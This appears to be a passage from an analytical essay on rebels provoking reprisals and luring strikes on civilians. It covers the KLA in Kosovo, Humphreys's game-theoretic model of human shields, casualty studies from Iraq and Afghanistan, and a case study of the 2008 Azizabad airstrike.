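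In another interview, PBS's *Hashim Thaci*, Thaçi came close to denying that the KLA had sought to provoke reprisals. He said it had tried "to spill as little blood as possible" and had often withdrawn to protect civilians. He also said the Račak massacre had greatly influenced international opinion. He could have recognized afterward that the massacre helped his cause without having planned it, but he also had an obvious reason to deny any such plan.

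Dugi Gorani, an Albanian negotiator at Rambouillet, described the incentive more openly, telling the BBC that the chances of intervention grew as more civilians died and that "the KLA of course realized that". He also recalled a foreign diplomat telling him that Kosovo would need to pass a "quota" of 5,000 deaths before diplomats would come to stay. Gorani's account shows that the KLA understood how it could benefit from civilian deaths, but he was describing other people's thinking, not an order he had given.

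Emrush Xhemajli, a KLA founder and senior commander, made the most direct admission when Kuperman interviewed him in 2000. He said the rebels had known that their attacks would have no military value, and that they aimed to "make the enemy show its real face" and to make it "more vicious". If the attacks could achieve nothing militarily, the rebels' plan depended on Serb reprisals rather than merely accepting them. Xhemajli did not say that he wanted civilians in particular to die, which leaves some room for doubt. But a press report from May 1998 supports the harsher reading. According to the report, which cited the pro-KLA politician Bardhyl Mahmuti, the rebels aimed to "attract heavy Yugoslav barrages and thus win strong international sympathy".

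The evidence makes it likely that at least some KLA leaders wanted reprisals. It does not show that all of them did, or that every attack on a police patrol was meant to provoke reprisals.

A recent war crimes verdict does not settle the question either. In September 2026 judges sentenced Thaçi and Jakup Krasniqi to 25 years in prison each. Krasniqi, the KLA's deputy commander, had also told Kuperman that the danger to civilians was well known. According to the Kosovo Specialist Chambers' *Hashim Thaçi and co-defendants found guilty of war crimes* (2026), the crimes were the detention, torture and murder of people the KLA saw as opponents, including other Kosovo Albanians. The judges did not convict anyone of provoking reprisals. OBCT's *Kosovo, anger and disappointment for the conviction of KLA leaders* (2026) calls the verdict a first-instance ruling.

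### Does the insurance theory hold up?

Arman Grigorian, another political scientist, accepts Kuperman's account of the facts but doubts that it explains why the violence escalated. He argues that both sides could see NATO's threats, so if the threats made a rebel victory more likely, Belgrade had as much reason to offer more as the rebels had to ask for it. On this view, the prospect of intervention should change the terms of a settlement without making war more likely. Grigorian instead attributes the escalation to incomplete information about how Belgrade and NATO ranked the possible outcomes.

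Kuperman anticipated this problem and suggests that a government may misjudge the chance of intervention, or may fight anyway to discourage other groups from rebelling. This brings him close to Grigorian, since both need more than the hope of rescue to explain the war. The events of 1998 and 1999 fit this combined account fairly well. Milošević gave way in October 1998, when NATO demanded a ceasefire and a withdrawal, but refused at Rambouillet, when the demands threatened his control of the province. Theory alone doesn't rule out Kuperman's argument either. In the formal model of *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization*, interventions that make war less destructive across the board also make conflict more likely.

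Grigorian's other objection is that moral hazard requires an insurer who doesn't want the loss. If Western officials encouraged the rebels to fight, the theory does not apply, just as an insurance company that asks a customer to burn down his house is not a victim of fraud. There is some evidence that they did. Xhemajli said that Western intelligence officers had been less opposed to a rebellion than the diplomats were, and the Kosovo journalist Shkëlzen Maliqi remembered foreign diplomats saying in private, "you need to fight". Bílková takes Grigorian to mean that the intervening powers wanted the Serbian violence and helped to prepare it, but his objection only requires him to ask why NATO did not make its protection conditional on the rebels' good behaviour.

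Kuperman answers that NATO did try to discourage the rebels. Western officials said repeatedly that the alliance would not become the KLA's air force, but the rebels didn't believe them, because they expected television pictures of suffering civilians to force NATO to intervene. *Just Another Civil War* (Kushi, 2023), which draws on fieldwork and NATO's archives, also attributes the intervention to a change in how Western elites saw the conflict. If she is right, foreign perceptions were at least the right target for the rebels' strategy.

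Bílková criticizes the comparison with insurance. An insurance contract has two parties, but an intervention involves at least three, and the third is a state that, unlike a fire, chooses how to respond. Rebels also have no contract with NATO, pay no premium and cannot sue if it does not intervene, so Bílková thinks rational rebels would need serious reasons to believe that intervention was more likely than not.

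That last requirement is too strict. A gamble with poor odds can still be rational if the prize is large enough, especially if someone else bears most of the losses. Bílková herself notes that the people who decide to take a risk in war are often not the ones who suffer from it. A rebel commander may lose very little when Serbian police burn a village. Formal models of when fighters gain by drawing fire on civilians have to take this into account.

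Her point about the state is more useful. She proposes that the theory also consider how likely the state is to commit mass violence and how likely outsiders are to intervene against it. Both were likely in Kosovo, because Milošević's Yugoslavia had a record of brutality and few allies. Soon afterwards, Albanian rebels in Macedonia used violence in the hope of the same result but didn't get it. The Macedonian government was more reluctant to use force and had close ties to NATO countries. Kuperman's explanation is that Western governments lost interest in such causes after the attacks of 11 September 2001. This fits Macedonia poorly, because the two sides had signed a peace agreement the month before.

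According to Bílková, a third critic, Jon Western, argues that it is hard to say who provoked whom in Kosovo, and one-sided to blame the KLA for the whole escalation. This objection is partly fair, since the Albanians had lived under a repressive government for years before the KLA rose to prominence. But a rebel group can have a real grievance and still provoke reprisals deliberately, and a good cause may make it easier to turn those reprisals into foreign support.

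### The reprisals were still crimes

The KLA's attacks gave Serbian forces a reason to fight the KLA, but did not justify killing villagers or expelling hundreds of thousands of people. The presiding judge at Thaçi's trial referred to the crimes that Serbian forces "undoubtedly committed" against Kosovo Albanians, although the trial was not about those crimes.

Kuperman's wording sometimes blurs the distinction between militants and the rest of their group. He summarises one study of mass killings as showing that the victim group usually "provoked its own demise". In Kosovo, the KLA shot the policemen, but the Serbian forces also expelled families who had spent the decade following Rugova.

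He is also inconsistent about how restrained the Serbian campaign was before NATO's bombing. In one passage he writes that it killed several hundred civilians in 1998, and in another that it killed a few hundred people, mostly rebels and their supporters. The difference matters because he argues that Belgrade might have ended the rebellion with that death toll if the United States had not stepped in.

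To stop rewarding provocation, Kuperman proposes that outside powers refuse to intervene for rebels unless the state's retaliation is "grossly disproportionate", and that they put much more money and effort into helping nonviolent groups. The refusal could backfire, because a ruthless commander could infer from a higher threshold how bad the reprisals have to get, and Gorani's diplomat had already named a number. Helping peaceful movements earlier carries less of that risk, and it would have addressed Surroi's complaint. Kuperman admits that the plan would fail if rebels did not believe it.

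### Provoked but not deceived

Kuperman calls deliberate provocation "fraudulent" in the insurance sense. His theory does not require the KLA to have tricked the Serbian forces, though the word could suggest that it did. Bílková points out that rebels can be open about wanting to provoke repression, and that footage of the victims may still compel outsiders to act.

The KLA's strategy relied on Serbian forces taking revenge on people they knew to be civilians, whereas a lured strike depends on the enemy mistaking civilians for a military target. Some Serbian soldiers may have mistaken villagers for fighters, but the strategy did not require it. A soldier who knowingly attacks civilians lacks the legal defence that a convincing false cue might provide. A lure can also succeed against an army that is trying to spare civilians, while provocation needs an enemy willing to harm them.

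## A model of when fighters gain by drawing fire on civilians

Kuperman's theory explains provocation by the hope of foreign rescue, and it mostly leaves out what the endangered civilians conclude from an attack. In *Human shields* (2026), Macartan Humphreys, a political scientist at the WZB research centre in Berlin, includes those conclusions in the fighters' calculation. He asks when rebels would hide among civilians despite expecting the state to attack, or because they expect it. He presented the model in a talk dated 21 May 2026, and it is still work in progress. He is revising one part, another rests on a conjecture, and he has not yet tested any of it against data.

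In the model, rebels decide how many of their fighters to hide among civilians, and the state decides how much force to use where those civilians live. The civilians watch and judge how much the state cares about their lives. Humphreys writes that rebels might hide there for camouflage, because they trust the state not to shoot, or to force the state to show how little it values civilians. Only the last reason resembles the motive for luring a strike.

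### What each side wants

The rebels' payoff is u_R and the state's is u_S:

u_R = r(1 − sk) + (1 − r)(1 − q) − βθ̂_S − θ_R s

u_S = −r(1 − sk) − (1 − r)(1 − q) + βθ̂_S − θ_S s

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r | The share of the rebels' fighters who hide among civilians, from 0 to 1 |
| s | How much force the state uses in populated areas, from 0 to 1 |
| k | How well an attack picks out hidden fighters: at full force, the share of them it kills |
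| q | A fighter's risk of death if he stays away from civilians |
| θ_S and θ_R | How much the state and the rebels each mind violence among civilians |
| θ̂_S | How much civilians believe the state minds it |
| β | How much weight the two sides give to that belief |

The first two terms add up the fighters who survive, a total the rebels want to be high and the state wants to be low. The third term is reputation. The rebels gain, and the state loses, when civilians come to think that the state is callous. The two sides can agree only on the last term. If both care about civilians at all, both lose something when the state uses force among them.

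### Full information and no deaths

Suppose first that everyone knows how much the state cares. An attack then reveals nothing new, and the reputation term drops out. The only part of the state's payoff that still depends on force is

s(rk − θ_S)

For each unit of force, the state gains rk in dead fighters and loses θ_S because it minds the harm to civilians. It attacks only if the gain exceeds the loss, that is, only if r > θ_S/k.

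The rebels can work this out too. As long as the state holds fire, every fighter who moves in among civilians escapes the risk q, so the rebels keep moving fighters in until any more would trigger an attack. They stop at

r* = min(θ_S/k, 1)

and no civilians die. The "min" covers a state so reluctant that it would hold fire even if every fighter hid.

If θ_S = 0.3 and k = 0.6, the threshold is 0.3/0.6, so r* = 0.5 and half the fighters hide. If the state gets better at picking out fighters in a crowd and k rises to 0.9, the threshold falls to 0.3/0.9 and only a third can hide safely. If the rebels had still hidden half their fighters, the state would have gained 0.45 and lost 0.3 by attacking at full force, so it would have attacked.

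Human shielding works when it deters an attack. Ethics & International Affairs' *The Paradox of Using Human Shields in War* (2014) describes clips that Israel released from its 2008–2009 war in Gaza. In them, Hamas put civilians on the roofs of buildings suspected of holding arms, and Israeli forces held back. The clips may not be typical, since an army is more likely to publish its restraint than its lapses. The essay argues that guerrillas are sometimes permitted to use shields to deter an attack, but not to provoke a disproportionate one and "stoke world opinion".

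The no-deaths result is less general than Humphreys states. His formulas also allow for a case in which hiding, even under attack, is so much safer than fighting in the open that the rebels hide everyone and accept the attack. For instance, if θ_S and θ_R are both 0.1, k is 0.4 and q is 0.9, the rebels get a payoff of 0.325 by stopping at the threshold of a quarter, but 0.5 by hiding everyone under full attack. Civilians then die even though nobody was uncertain about anything. The rebels gain nothing from the deaths themselves, which result from their use of cover. This case can't arise in the two worked examples, whatever the value of q.

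Humphreys himself points out another exception. Some violence returns if using light force harms the state very little and each further increase in force harms it more than the last.

### How doubt about the state brings violence back

In the next version of the model, the state knows its own character but the rebels and civilians can only guess at it, so the rebels no longer know exactly where the threshold is.

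A variation on the worked example shows why that matters. It keeps k at 0.6, leaves out reputation for now, and makes the state equally likely to be callous (θ_S = 0.1) or careful (θ_S = 0.5). A callous state attacks if more than a sixth of the fighters hide among civilians, and a careful one only if more than five-sixths do. If q is 0.6 and θ_R is 0.1, hiding a sixth of the fighters provokes neither type and gives the rebels 0.5. Hiding five-sixths gives them 0.9 against a careful state and 0.3 against a callous one, for an average of 0.6. They therefore hide five-sixths, and the state attacks half the time.

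These rebels would be far better off without the attack, but civilians learn about the state from it. In Humphreys's model, the most callous states attack and so reveal how callous they are, while the more moderate ones all hold fire, so civilians cannot tell them apart. Once reputation counts, the rebels have a reason to hide more fighters among civilians, and the state has a reason not to shoot. Humphreys finds that the net effect can be more violence or less.

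He is also starting to look at what happens if the outside world stops punishing states for civilian deaths. He models this by adding a penalty, π, to the state's cost of using force, which becomes (θ_S + π)s, and then shrinking π. With full information, he expects rebels to hide fewer fighters and the state still not to attack. With uncertainty, he expects more violence. He also thinks a smaller penalty may give rebels more reason to test the state, because under a heavy one it is harder to tell whether a state that holds fire is decent or just fears sanctions. He calls all of this conjecture.

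### Three conditions for wanting the attack

In the last version of the model, the rebels know the state's character, and the civilians are unsure about both sides. Rebels who hide among civilians near a callous state know that it will attack, so they can no longer blame the attack on bad luck. Humphreys finds that they may still hide there, but only under three conditions.

The rebels gain by drawing fire on civilians only if they care more about reputation than the state does. If both care equally, the damage to the state's reputation that would reward the rebels is also enough to deter the state from firing, so the rebels have no attack to exploit.

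The civilians must also not assume that if one side is humane, the other is inhumane. Otherwise, the rebels' reputation depends too heavily on what people conclude about the state.

The rebels must also be fairly popular to begin with, compared with the state. Humphreys offers this as a conjecture and gives no argument for it in the talk. A plausible reason is that people who already distrust the rebels will blame them for bringing the war into their street.

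All three conditions concern local civilians, whereas the KLA's main audience was NATO. *Subsidizing Rebels, Taxing Atrocities* (Kydd 2017) deals with the foreign audience. Kydd accepts Kuperman's argument about provocation, but in his own model the government kills civilians because doing so helps it win. Unconditional aid to the rebels therefore leads the government to kill more civilians, while strikes that punish atrocities lead it to kill fewer, at the risk of a longer war. An army lured into killing civilians gets no such military benefit from their deaths, so in principle it should be easier to persuade to stop.

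### When the attacker is wrong about who is there

Humphreys assumes throughout that the state sees how many fighters are hiding among the civilians. A lured strike depends on the state getting this wrong, so his results do not cover it. The steps below, which he has not proposed or proved, are an inference from his payoffs.

The state discussed earlier, with θ_S = 0.3 and k = 0.6, attacks when it believes that more than half the fighters are in a populated area. Suppose a false cue convinces it that 70 per cent of them are there, when none are. It expects to gain 0.42 from an attack and lose 0.3, so it attacks. The attack kills civilians but no fighters, and the state loses 0.3, plus any damage to its reputation. It would have held fire had it known the truth.

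The rebels lose no fighters either. Their payoff falls only by θ_R, their concern for the dead, and rises by β times the fall in the civilians' opinion of the state. If the civilians first thought the state equally likely to be callous (0.1) or careful (0.5), their average estimate was 0.3. If they believe that only a callous state would have fired, the estimate drops by 0.2, to 0.1. With θ_R at 0.1, the rebels gain from the lure whenever β is above 0.5. The reward could also take another form, such as the withdrawal of a weapon after public outrage.

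But that calculation works only if the civilians don't suspect a trick. Suppose they think a careful state would fall for this one a quarter as often as a callous one. After the strike they put the chance that the state is callous at 80 per cent, and their estimate falls only to 0.18. β now has to be above about 0.83. If they think the trick would have deceived both kinds of state equally often, they learn nothing about the state's character from the strike, and the rebels gain nothing. So the rebels have to deceive the army about the target and the public about why the army fired.

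The public may still learn something about the army's competence, because an army that checks its targets badly will fall for more tricks. People may resent carelessness almost as much as callousness, but Humphreys's θ_S measures only how much the state cares, so it doesn't capture this effect.

In the original model, better weapons (raising k from 0.6 to 0.9) discouraged rebels from hiding among civilians. When a state is working from false information, the same change lowers its threshold for attacking to a belief that just over a third of the fighters are present. A state that trusts its ability to pick out fighters needs less evidence that many are present, but that trust is misplaced if the cue is false.

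### Does killing civilians cost the attacker support?

Humphreys assumes that rebels benefit when a strike damages the state's reputation. Research from Iraq and Afghanistan mostly supports this, though all of it covers civilian harm in general, without separating out strikes that fighters deliberately drew.

Condra and Shapiro (2012), in *Who Takes the Blame?*, tracked Iraq's 104 districts week by week from February 2004 to February 2009. Their data on civilian deaths came from Iraq Body Count, a nonprofit that compiles them from media reports and from hospital and morgue figures. Their data on 168,730 insurgent attacks came from the US-led Coalition's incident reports. They argued that, after accounting for how violent a district was, it was largely luck whether a stray round hit a civilian, and they used this chance variation to estimate cause and effect.

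They then compared weeks in districts with similar recent histories of violence. For each civilian the Coalition killed, insurgents carried out about 0.16 extra attacks per 100,000 residents the following week. The median Coalition incident killed two civilians, so in a district of average size (about 277,000 people) it led to roughly 0.9 extra attacks. The increase lasted between two and five weeks. When insurgents killed civilians, attacks fell slightly the next week, but in this comparison the fall was too small to distinguish from zero.

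The direction of the Coalition effect is more certain than its size. Using their other main method, a regression on week-to-week changes, Condra and Shapiro estimate that each death led to only about 0.0027 extra attacks per 100,000 people, roughly one-sixtieth of their first estimate. They acknowledge that the two methods use different samples and do not match exactly. The effect also came from the more urban districts, and elsewhere it was in the opposite direction.

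Condra and Shapiro think the link is that civilians angry or frightened after a Coalition killing tell Coalition troops less about insurgents, who can then operate more freely. They had no data on tips, but Shaver and Shapiro later used newly declassified records from Iraq in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (2016) and found that Coalition forces received fewer tips after government forces accidentally killed civilians.

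Condra and Shapiro suggest three reasons for the silence. Civilians may infer from the deaths that a government set up by the Coalition would place little value on their lives, which is very close to Humphreys's reputation term. They may also fear for their own safety or want revenge. Condra and Shapiro do not try to determine which reason is correct. The answer matters for lured strikes because proof of a trick might correct a belief about the Coalition's values, but it would do less to reassure someone who no longer feels safe near its troops.

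Killing civilians does not always help the other side. Condra and Shapiro cite a 2009 study of Chechnya in which the political scientist Jason Lyall found that random artillery fire on villages reduced insurgent activity there.

### Measuring support in Afghanistan

Attacks are only an indirect sign of what people think. Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013), in *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, tried to measure support itself in the Pashtun heartland of the Taliban insurgency. Asking villagers directly whether they backed the Taliban would have been dangerous and probably useless, so the researchers used an endorsement experiment. Each man gave his opinion of four real reform proposals, such as an overhaul of the prisons. At random, some men heard that the proposals came from the Taliban, some heard that they came from foreign forces, and the rest heard no name. The researchers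 measured support for the Taliban by how much more the men who heard its name liked the proposals than the men who heard no name.

According to Lyall, Imai and Blair's 2011 working paper, an earlier version of the study, the team interviewed 2,754 men in 204 villages in January and February 2011. Of these, 37 per cent said that ISAF, the NATO-led force, had harmed them or their families in the past year, and 33 per cent said the same of the Taliban. Harm included property damage.

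Men harmed by ISAF supported it less and the Taliban more, while men harmed by the Taliban supported the Taliban only slightly less and did not support ISAF more. The working paper estimates this asymmetry at 0.42 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.81), so it could be large or close to zero. The researchers attribute it to group loyalty, which leads people to excuse harm by their own side as forced on it by circumstances and to take harm by outsiders as proof of what outsiders are like.

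This is roughly the result that a side setting a lure would hope for, and it fits Humphreys's conditions fairly well. The Taliban was the more popular side, with 162 of the 204 villages leaning towards it, and its bad behaviour did not automatically improve ISAF's standing, as it would have if support were zero-sum. But the Taliban gained most from ISAF's violence among tribes that had not already sided with it, because its existing supporters had little room to become more supportive.

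The researchers randomised the endorsements but could not randomise the harm, so a man who already hated ISAF may have been readier to report that it had hurt him. When the team replaced the men's own accounts with records of violence near each village, including ISAF's data on civilian casualties, it found no consistent link between violence and attitudes. But Lyall, Blair and Imai (2014) write in a summary of their work that attitudes helped to predict later insurgent attacks, so the answers seem to have reflected real views.

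The effect also seemed weaker among men who had only heard of ISAF harming people in their area, though the estimate is too imprecise to be sure. Propaganda about a lured strike has to influence mostly people who, like these men, only hear about the harm.

*The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, an economics working paper, found strong evidence that insurgent violence rose in Afghan areas where international forces had caused civilian casualties, over a longer period than the few weeks that Condra and Shapiro observed in Iraq. The benefit to insurgents may therefore have lasted longer in Afghanistan.

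### Who gets the blame

Whether fighters gain from a lure depends on whom people blame, and people do not always blame whoever caused the deaths. ISAF attributed 89 per cent of the incidents that killed or wounded civilians in 2010 to the Taliban, yet slightly more of the men in the survey reported harm from ISAF than from the Taliban. Part of the gap comes from property damage, which ISAF's figures left out. Lyall and colleagues also suggest that some villagers blamed ISAF for the Taliban's roadside bombs, reasoning that the bombs would not have been there without ISAF. People who reason like that might still blame ISAF for a lured strike even after learning that the Taliban had set it up.

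Other evidence suggests that harming civilians can hurt insurgents when their responsibility is plain. *Civilian Harm, Wartime Informing, and Counterinsurgent Operations* (Wright, Condra and colleagues, 2025) used military records from Afghanistan between 2006 and 2014 and found that a one-standard-deviation rise in insurgent attacks that harmed civilians increased tips to security forces by about 12 per cent the following week. Mortar and rocket attacks had no clear effect, probably because people often could not see who had fired. The insurgents' responsibility is even harder to see in a lured strike, because the weapon belongs to the other side.

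Wright and colleagues could not obtain data on harm by government forces, so they used a survey of 86,524 Afghans. People who thought the government did too little to avoid harming civilians were about nine percentage points less likely to say they would very probably report a roadside bomb, while people who thought this of the insurgents were about eleven points more likely. These are correlations between opinions, but they suggest that an army's reputation for taking care matters as well as its record.

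*How Do Civilians Attribute Blame for State Indiscriminate Violence?* uses a postwar survey in Ukraine to test whether people judge a state's attack differently when rebels provoked it by using human shields. It finds that the answer depends on whether respondents had lived through violence themselves. Proof that someone had set a lure might therefore change minds in some places but not others.

Foreign audiences' reactions also depend on who the victims are. In surveys and experiments with Americans, *How civilian casualty* (2025) found that news of civilian harm raised support for US involvement when the victims were from an allied country, but not when they were from an adversary. A side that hopes to draw in the United States by getting civilians killed would need Americans to already see those civilians as friends.

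The attacker can also reduce the damage afterwards. ISAF sometimes approached families it had harmed, typically with a payment of around $2,500. Among the men it had approached, the shift in support towards the Taliban almost vanished. They differed from men it had not approached by 0.91 standard deviations, more than twice the original asymmetry. Lyall and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, because ISAF was less likely to visit villages where it expected armed resistance. It had approached only 16 per cent of the men who said it had harmed them, compared with more than 60 per cent for the Taliban.

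## Azizabad, 2008: an airstrike blamed on false information

In the early hours of 22 August 2008, American special forces and Afghan commandos raided Azizabad, a village in the Shindand district of western Afghanistan, looking for a Taliban commander. An American gunship and a drone supported them from the air. Outside investigators later counted between 78 and 92 dead civilians. The Afghan government said that a local man had given the Americans false information. If so, he probably wanted particular people killed and did not need public outrage, so his motive was different from the one in Humphreys's model.

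### Two warlords and two informants

The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into the Role and Oversight of Private Security Contractors in Afghanistan* (2010) gives the fullest account of the background. In 2007 the security company ArmorGroup recruited many of its guards for building work at Shindand airbase through two local warlords, Timor Shah and Mohammad Nader (Nadir Khan in the Senate report). That December Nader shot Timor Shah dead in a bazaar. A contractor's security manager said afterwards, "If you rub somebody out, you'll get a bigger piece of the pie." Timor Shah's brother, Reza Khan, took over his side of the business. By the summer of 2008 Reza Khan was also supplying guards, vehicles and other staff to a UN mine-clearance project for about $12,350 a month.

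American troops at the nearby base had doubts about both men. The team leader considered Nader a "mid-level Taliban manager", and the unit proposed him to NATO's command as a target. A Marine officer thought he was just a "low level thug", and the command rejected the proposal. An Army sergeant had heard from only one source that Reza Khan gave contract money to the Taliban.

The sergeant also dealt with two informants, whom he called Romeo and Juliet. They had told him that Reza Khan planned to buy a government post for Mullah Sadeq, a Taliban commander whom the Americans blamed for roadside bombings in two provinces. On 21 August they reported that Sadeq and other Taliban would meet at Reza Khan's house that night. A Marine officer emailed a colleague, who replied that Sadeq was Reza Khan's nephew and wanted his uncle's help with some kind of deal. That afternoon the informants returned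 with a third person, whose identity the published report withholds. This person described the security arrangements for the meeting. That night the informants phoned to pass on word that Sadeq had arrived, and the unit received final approval for the raid.

According to the committee, everything the Americans knew about the meeting itself came through this one pair. The emailed reply came from someone else, and the committee treats it as corroborating the pair's earlier statements about Sadeq's dealings with Reza Khan. But as the committee describes it, the reply did not mention a meeting that night.

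Azizabad was also full of guests, as families had come from around the region for a ceremony in memory of Timor Shah. Villagers gave this as one reason why so many children died (Straziuso, *Attack failed to kill any Taleban fighter*, 2008). The Afghan commandos had little chance to find out about the guests. One of their senior commanders told the Afghanistan Independent Human Rights Commission that the Americans had given him an hour to get 45 soldiers ready for an "unknown operation in unknown place" (*From Hope to Fear*, 2008).

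### How a raid became an airstrike

The tip led to a raid to capture or kill one man, and nobody had planned to bomb the village. As the troops approached, people fired on them from at least two directions and wounded an American. The team leader, who said he had not met such resistance in seven months in Afghanistan, was pinned down and called in an AC-130 gunship. It fired on the village over the next two hours, and a drone dropped a 500-pound bomb.

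According to the Senate report, the Americans left their base shortly after 9 p.m. and the fighting ended around midnight. Villagers said the fighting began at about 2 a.m. and went on until 8 a.m. Military logs often use Greenwich time, which is four and a half hours behind Afghan time, so the two accounts may agree about when the fighting started. They would still differ by more than three hours about when it ended.

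Real gunfire therefore prompted the airstrike. Anyone who planted the tip to get Reza Khan killed could reasonably have expected his guards to shoot at armed men arriving in the dark, especially during a feud. The Afghan commission points out that after 30 years of war, many civilians had weapons and would fight back if they thought someone was attacking their village.

Human Rights Watch's *Airstrikes* found no planned strike in 2008 that appeared to have harmed civilians. The harm came from strikes that troops called in at short notice. A false tip that only sends soldiers to a house can therefore lead to the more dangerous kind of strike, on a house that nobody has studied beforehand as a bombing target.

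### How the American death toll changed

| Who counted | Civilians killed | Fighters or armed men killed |
|---|---|---|
| First US statement | 0 | 30 |
| US review, late August | 5 | 25 |
| First formal US inquiry | 5–7 | 30–35 |
| Second US inquiry, October | 33 | 22 |
| Afghan human rights commission | 78 | 13 |
| Afghan government and UN | About 90 | None, according to the Afghan president's spokesman |

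In late August, an American official said, "We did not kill up to 90 civilians as has been alleged" (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine). No conclusive photos or video had emerged by then, according to Asia-Plus (2008). Mobile-phone footage then emerged showing at least 10 dead children and up to 40 other bodies. The footage, along with pressure from the UN and President Hamid Karzai, led the US to announce a new inquiry on 7 September under Air Force Brigadier General Michael Callan.

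Callan raised the civilian toll to 33. Reuters reported that at least 23 of them were identified from the footage: eight men, three women and 12 children. Callan dismissed the higher counts because they relied mainly on villagers' statements and limited forensic evidence, and because the people who made them had no access to American intelligence. Both governments made condolence payments to victims' relatives, which also gave some reason to suspect exaggeration.

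Human Rights Watch (2009) replied that Callan had been too quick to reject what villagers said, including their consistent claim that some graves held more than one body. It also criticised him for assuming that almost all the dead men were insurgents. But the dispute was mostly about how many people had died, and reclassifying the men would not reconcile Callan's count with the Afghan commission's. The commission counted 59 children and 16 women among the dead, which is already more than the 55 people Callan thought had died in total.

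The commission's figure looks more reliable. Its team reached Azizabad two days after the raid, spent three days there, interviewed 17 people and examined fresh graves in nine places. The commission also reported 13 armed men among the dead, which made it harder to defend the Afghan government's claim that the raid had not killed "a single Taleban". Callan's full report was classified, and the military released only a six-page summary.

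### Was the information false?

A higher civilian toll does not prove that the tip was false. The US said it had killed Sadeq, and Callan described the intelligence as credible. The Senate committee, which had no reason to favor the contractors or the military, also accepted that Reza Khan was hosting a Taliban meeting.

After the raid, troops found anti-tank mines, machine guns, 4,000 rounds of ammunition, ArmorGroup uniforms, an access badge for the airbase and what looked like sketches of the airfield. Karzai's spokesman, Humayun Hamidzada, explained the guns by saying, correctly, that the dead included employees of a security company. Reza Khan and seven of his men, all of whom worked for ArmorGroup or its sister company, died in the raid. Guards at an airbase would normally have rifles, uniforms and a badge, but anti-tank mines are harder to explain. The finds were good grounds for suspecting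 Reza Khan, but they could not show that Sadeq had come to the house that night.

The case against Nader rests largely on hearsay. A district official told the Afghan commission he was "sure" that a man with a grudge against Timor Shah's family had misled the Americans. Three days after the raid, a manager at ArmorGroup's sister company wrote that "it is believed" the local source belonged to Nader's militia and had pointed out Reza Khan's compound, but he did not say who believed it or why. He added, "You got to hand it to Pink, pretty shrewd," using the company's nickname for Nader.

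American troops who wanted Nader on a target list were unlikely to trust a tip that came openly from him. He could have used a go-between, possibly the unnamed third person, but the Senate report does not show any connection between them. Callan called the feud theory "disingenuous, without merit, and concretely disputed" by his evidence, which he did not publish.

Afghan police arrested three suspects in September 2008. At the end of the following February or the start of March (the sources differ by a day), a court in Herat sentenced Nader to death for giving the Americans "wrong information", according to *Afghan sentenced to death over killer US air strikes*. The verdict is very weak evidence that he did so. It came from a court of first instance, five months after the president's spokesman had publicly said that "total misinformation" caused the raid, and another authority later overruled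 it. The office of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told the Senate committee about the reversal in May 2010, but the committee gives no reason for it. The reversal does not prove Nader innocent, but it means that no judgment that he lied still stands.

Later accounts present the claim of false information as more settled than it was. Inter Press Service wrote that the Afghan commission's investigation had "revealed" that a former business partner of Timor Shah passed on false information. The commission had written only that it collected "some testimonies claiming" this.

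The tip may also have been both true and malicious. Sadeq belonged to the family and might well have come to the ceremony, and an enemy of the family could have reported him for that reason. In that case, the informants gave the Americans accurate information but left out that the house was full of mourners, and nobody on the American side found out.

### A feud or a Taliban trick

One anonymous American official described Azizabad as something like a lured strike, telling the *Washington Post* that the Taliban had learned how the US gathered its intelligence and had "figured out a way to misguide us". The Afghan commission quotes these remarks. The official's account would make the Taliban responsible for the deaths and explain the propaganda they got from them. But the official gave no details about the raid, and the claim does not fit the military's position that the intelligence was good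 and the raid had killed a Taliban commander.

A private feud is a likelier motive, if there was a false tip at all. Nader had killed Reza Khan's brother and had reason to fear Reza Khan himself. According to a press report that the Senate committee cites, the two sides were also competing for airbase contracts and for drug-smuggling routes into Iran. Reza Khan's death would have helped Nader whether or not any civilians died, and the publicity only brought him a death sentence. If the team leader was right that Nader worked with the Taliban, an enemy of the United States may have brought about the strike, but for his own reasons. The American-led coalition later accused Islamic State of baiting an airstrike in Mosul, and that group, unlike Nader, stood to gain from the civilian deaths themselves.

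Local people disagreed about whom to blame. Within a week of the raid, Reza Khan's younger brother told the mine-clearance company that he had no quarrel with NATO or the Afghan army, only with Nader, "who gave the information to the coalition". He was trying to keep the family's contract, so he had reason to be tactful. Others burned Afghan army vehicles, and ArmorGroup reported a "sharp increase" in roadside bombs in the days after the raid. This fits what Condra and Shapiro found in Iraq, but a few days in one district is weak evidence.

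### Checking a tip when everyone has a side

People also blamed other operations in Afghanistan on bad information. In June 2007 a body representing aid agencies listed ten operations that had killed many civilians, and said its sources attributed many of them to inaccurate or false reports about insurgents. After a later strike in Rostaq, Columbia Journalism Review said that a rival might have misdirected the Americans, or that they might have mistaken ordinary behaviour for hostile activity. In 2017 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism asked in *Anatomy of a US airstrike* whether Afghan strongmen were "calling the shots".

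The Afghan commission's main remedy was to consult trusted local officials and Afghan forces before an operation. At Azizabad, this might have revealed the memorial ceremony. But local officials have allies and enemies too. In 2007, an American officer asked the local governor and village elders whether they objected to Nader, then recommended him to the airbase contractors. The commission expected such contacts to reduce the risk of false intelligence but not eliminate it.

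### What changed after the raid

Karzai condemned the raid as a "unilateral operation", and on 25 August his cabinet called for a status of forces agreement, which would set formal terms for foreign troops in the country. The Afghan government reportedly dismissed two of its army commanders. Callan cleared the American troops of wrongdoing. President George W. Bush phoned Karzai to express regret, and his defence secretary, Robert Gates, apologised in Kabul two weeks later.

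The clearest change was to the rules for airstrikes. A US military study quoted by Type Investigations (2013) links Azizabad to directives that NATO's command and US Central Command issued in September 2008. NATO's version called for limits on strikes against residential compounds when its troops were not in imminent danger. General David McKiernan, who commanded the NATO force, dated it 2 September, five days before the US announced Callan's inquiry. He therefore did not wait for his own side to accept the higher death toll. He said that about 90 per cent of the directive restated existing procedures. The limit might not have prevented the strike on Azizabad, because the troops who called in the gunship were under fire.

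Despite the new rules, an American airstrike in Farah province on 4 May 2009 killed about 26 civilians by the military's count and 97 by the Afghan commission's. Stars and Stripes (2009) reported that Central Command admitted the forces involved "did not adhere" to all the guidance. In July McKiernan's successor, General Stanley McChrystal, issued a stricter directive, which the same military study links to the Farah strike. According to the U.S. Air Force, the directive allowed troops to bomb residential compounds only under very limited conditions.

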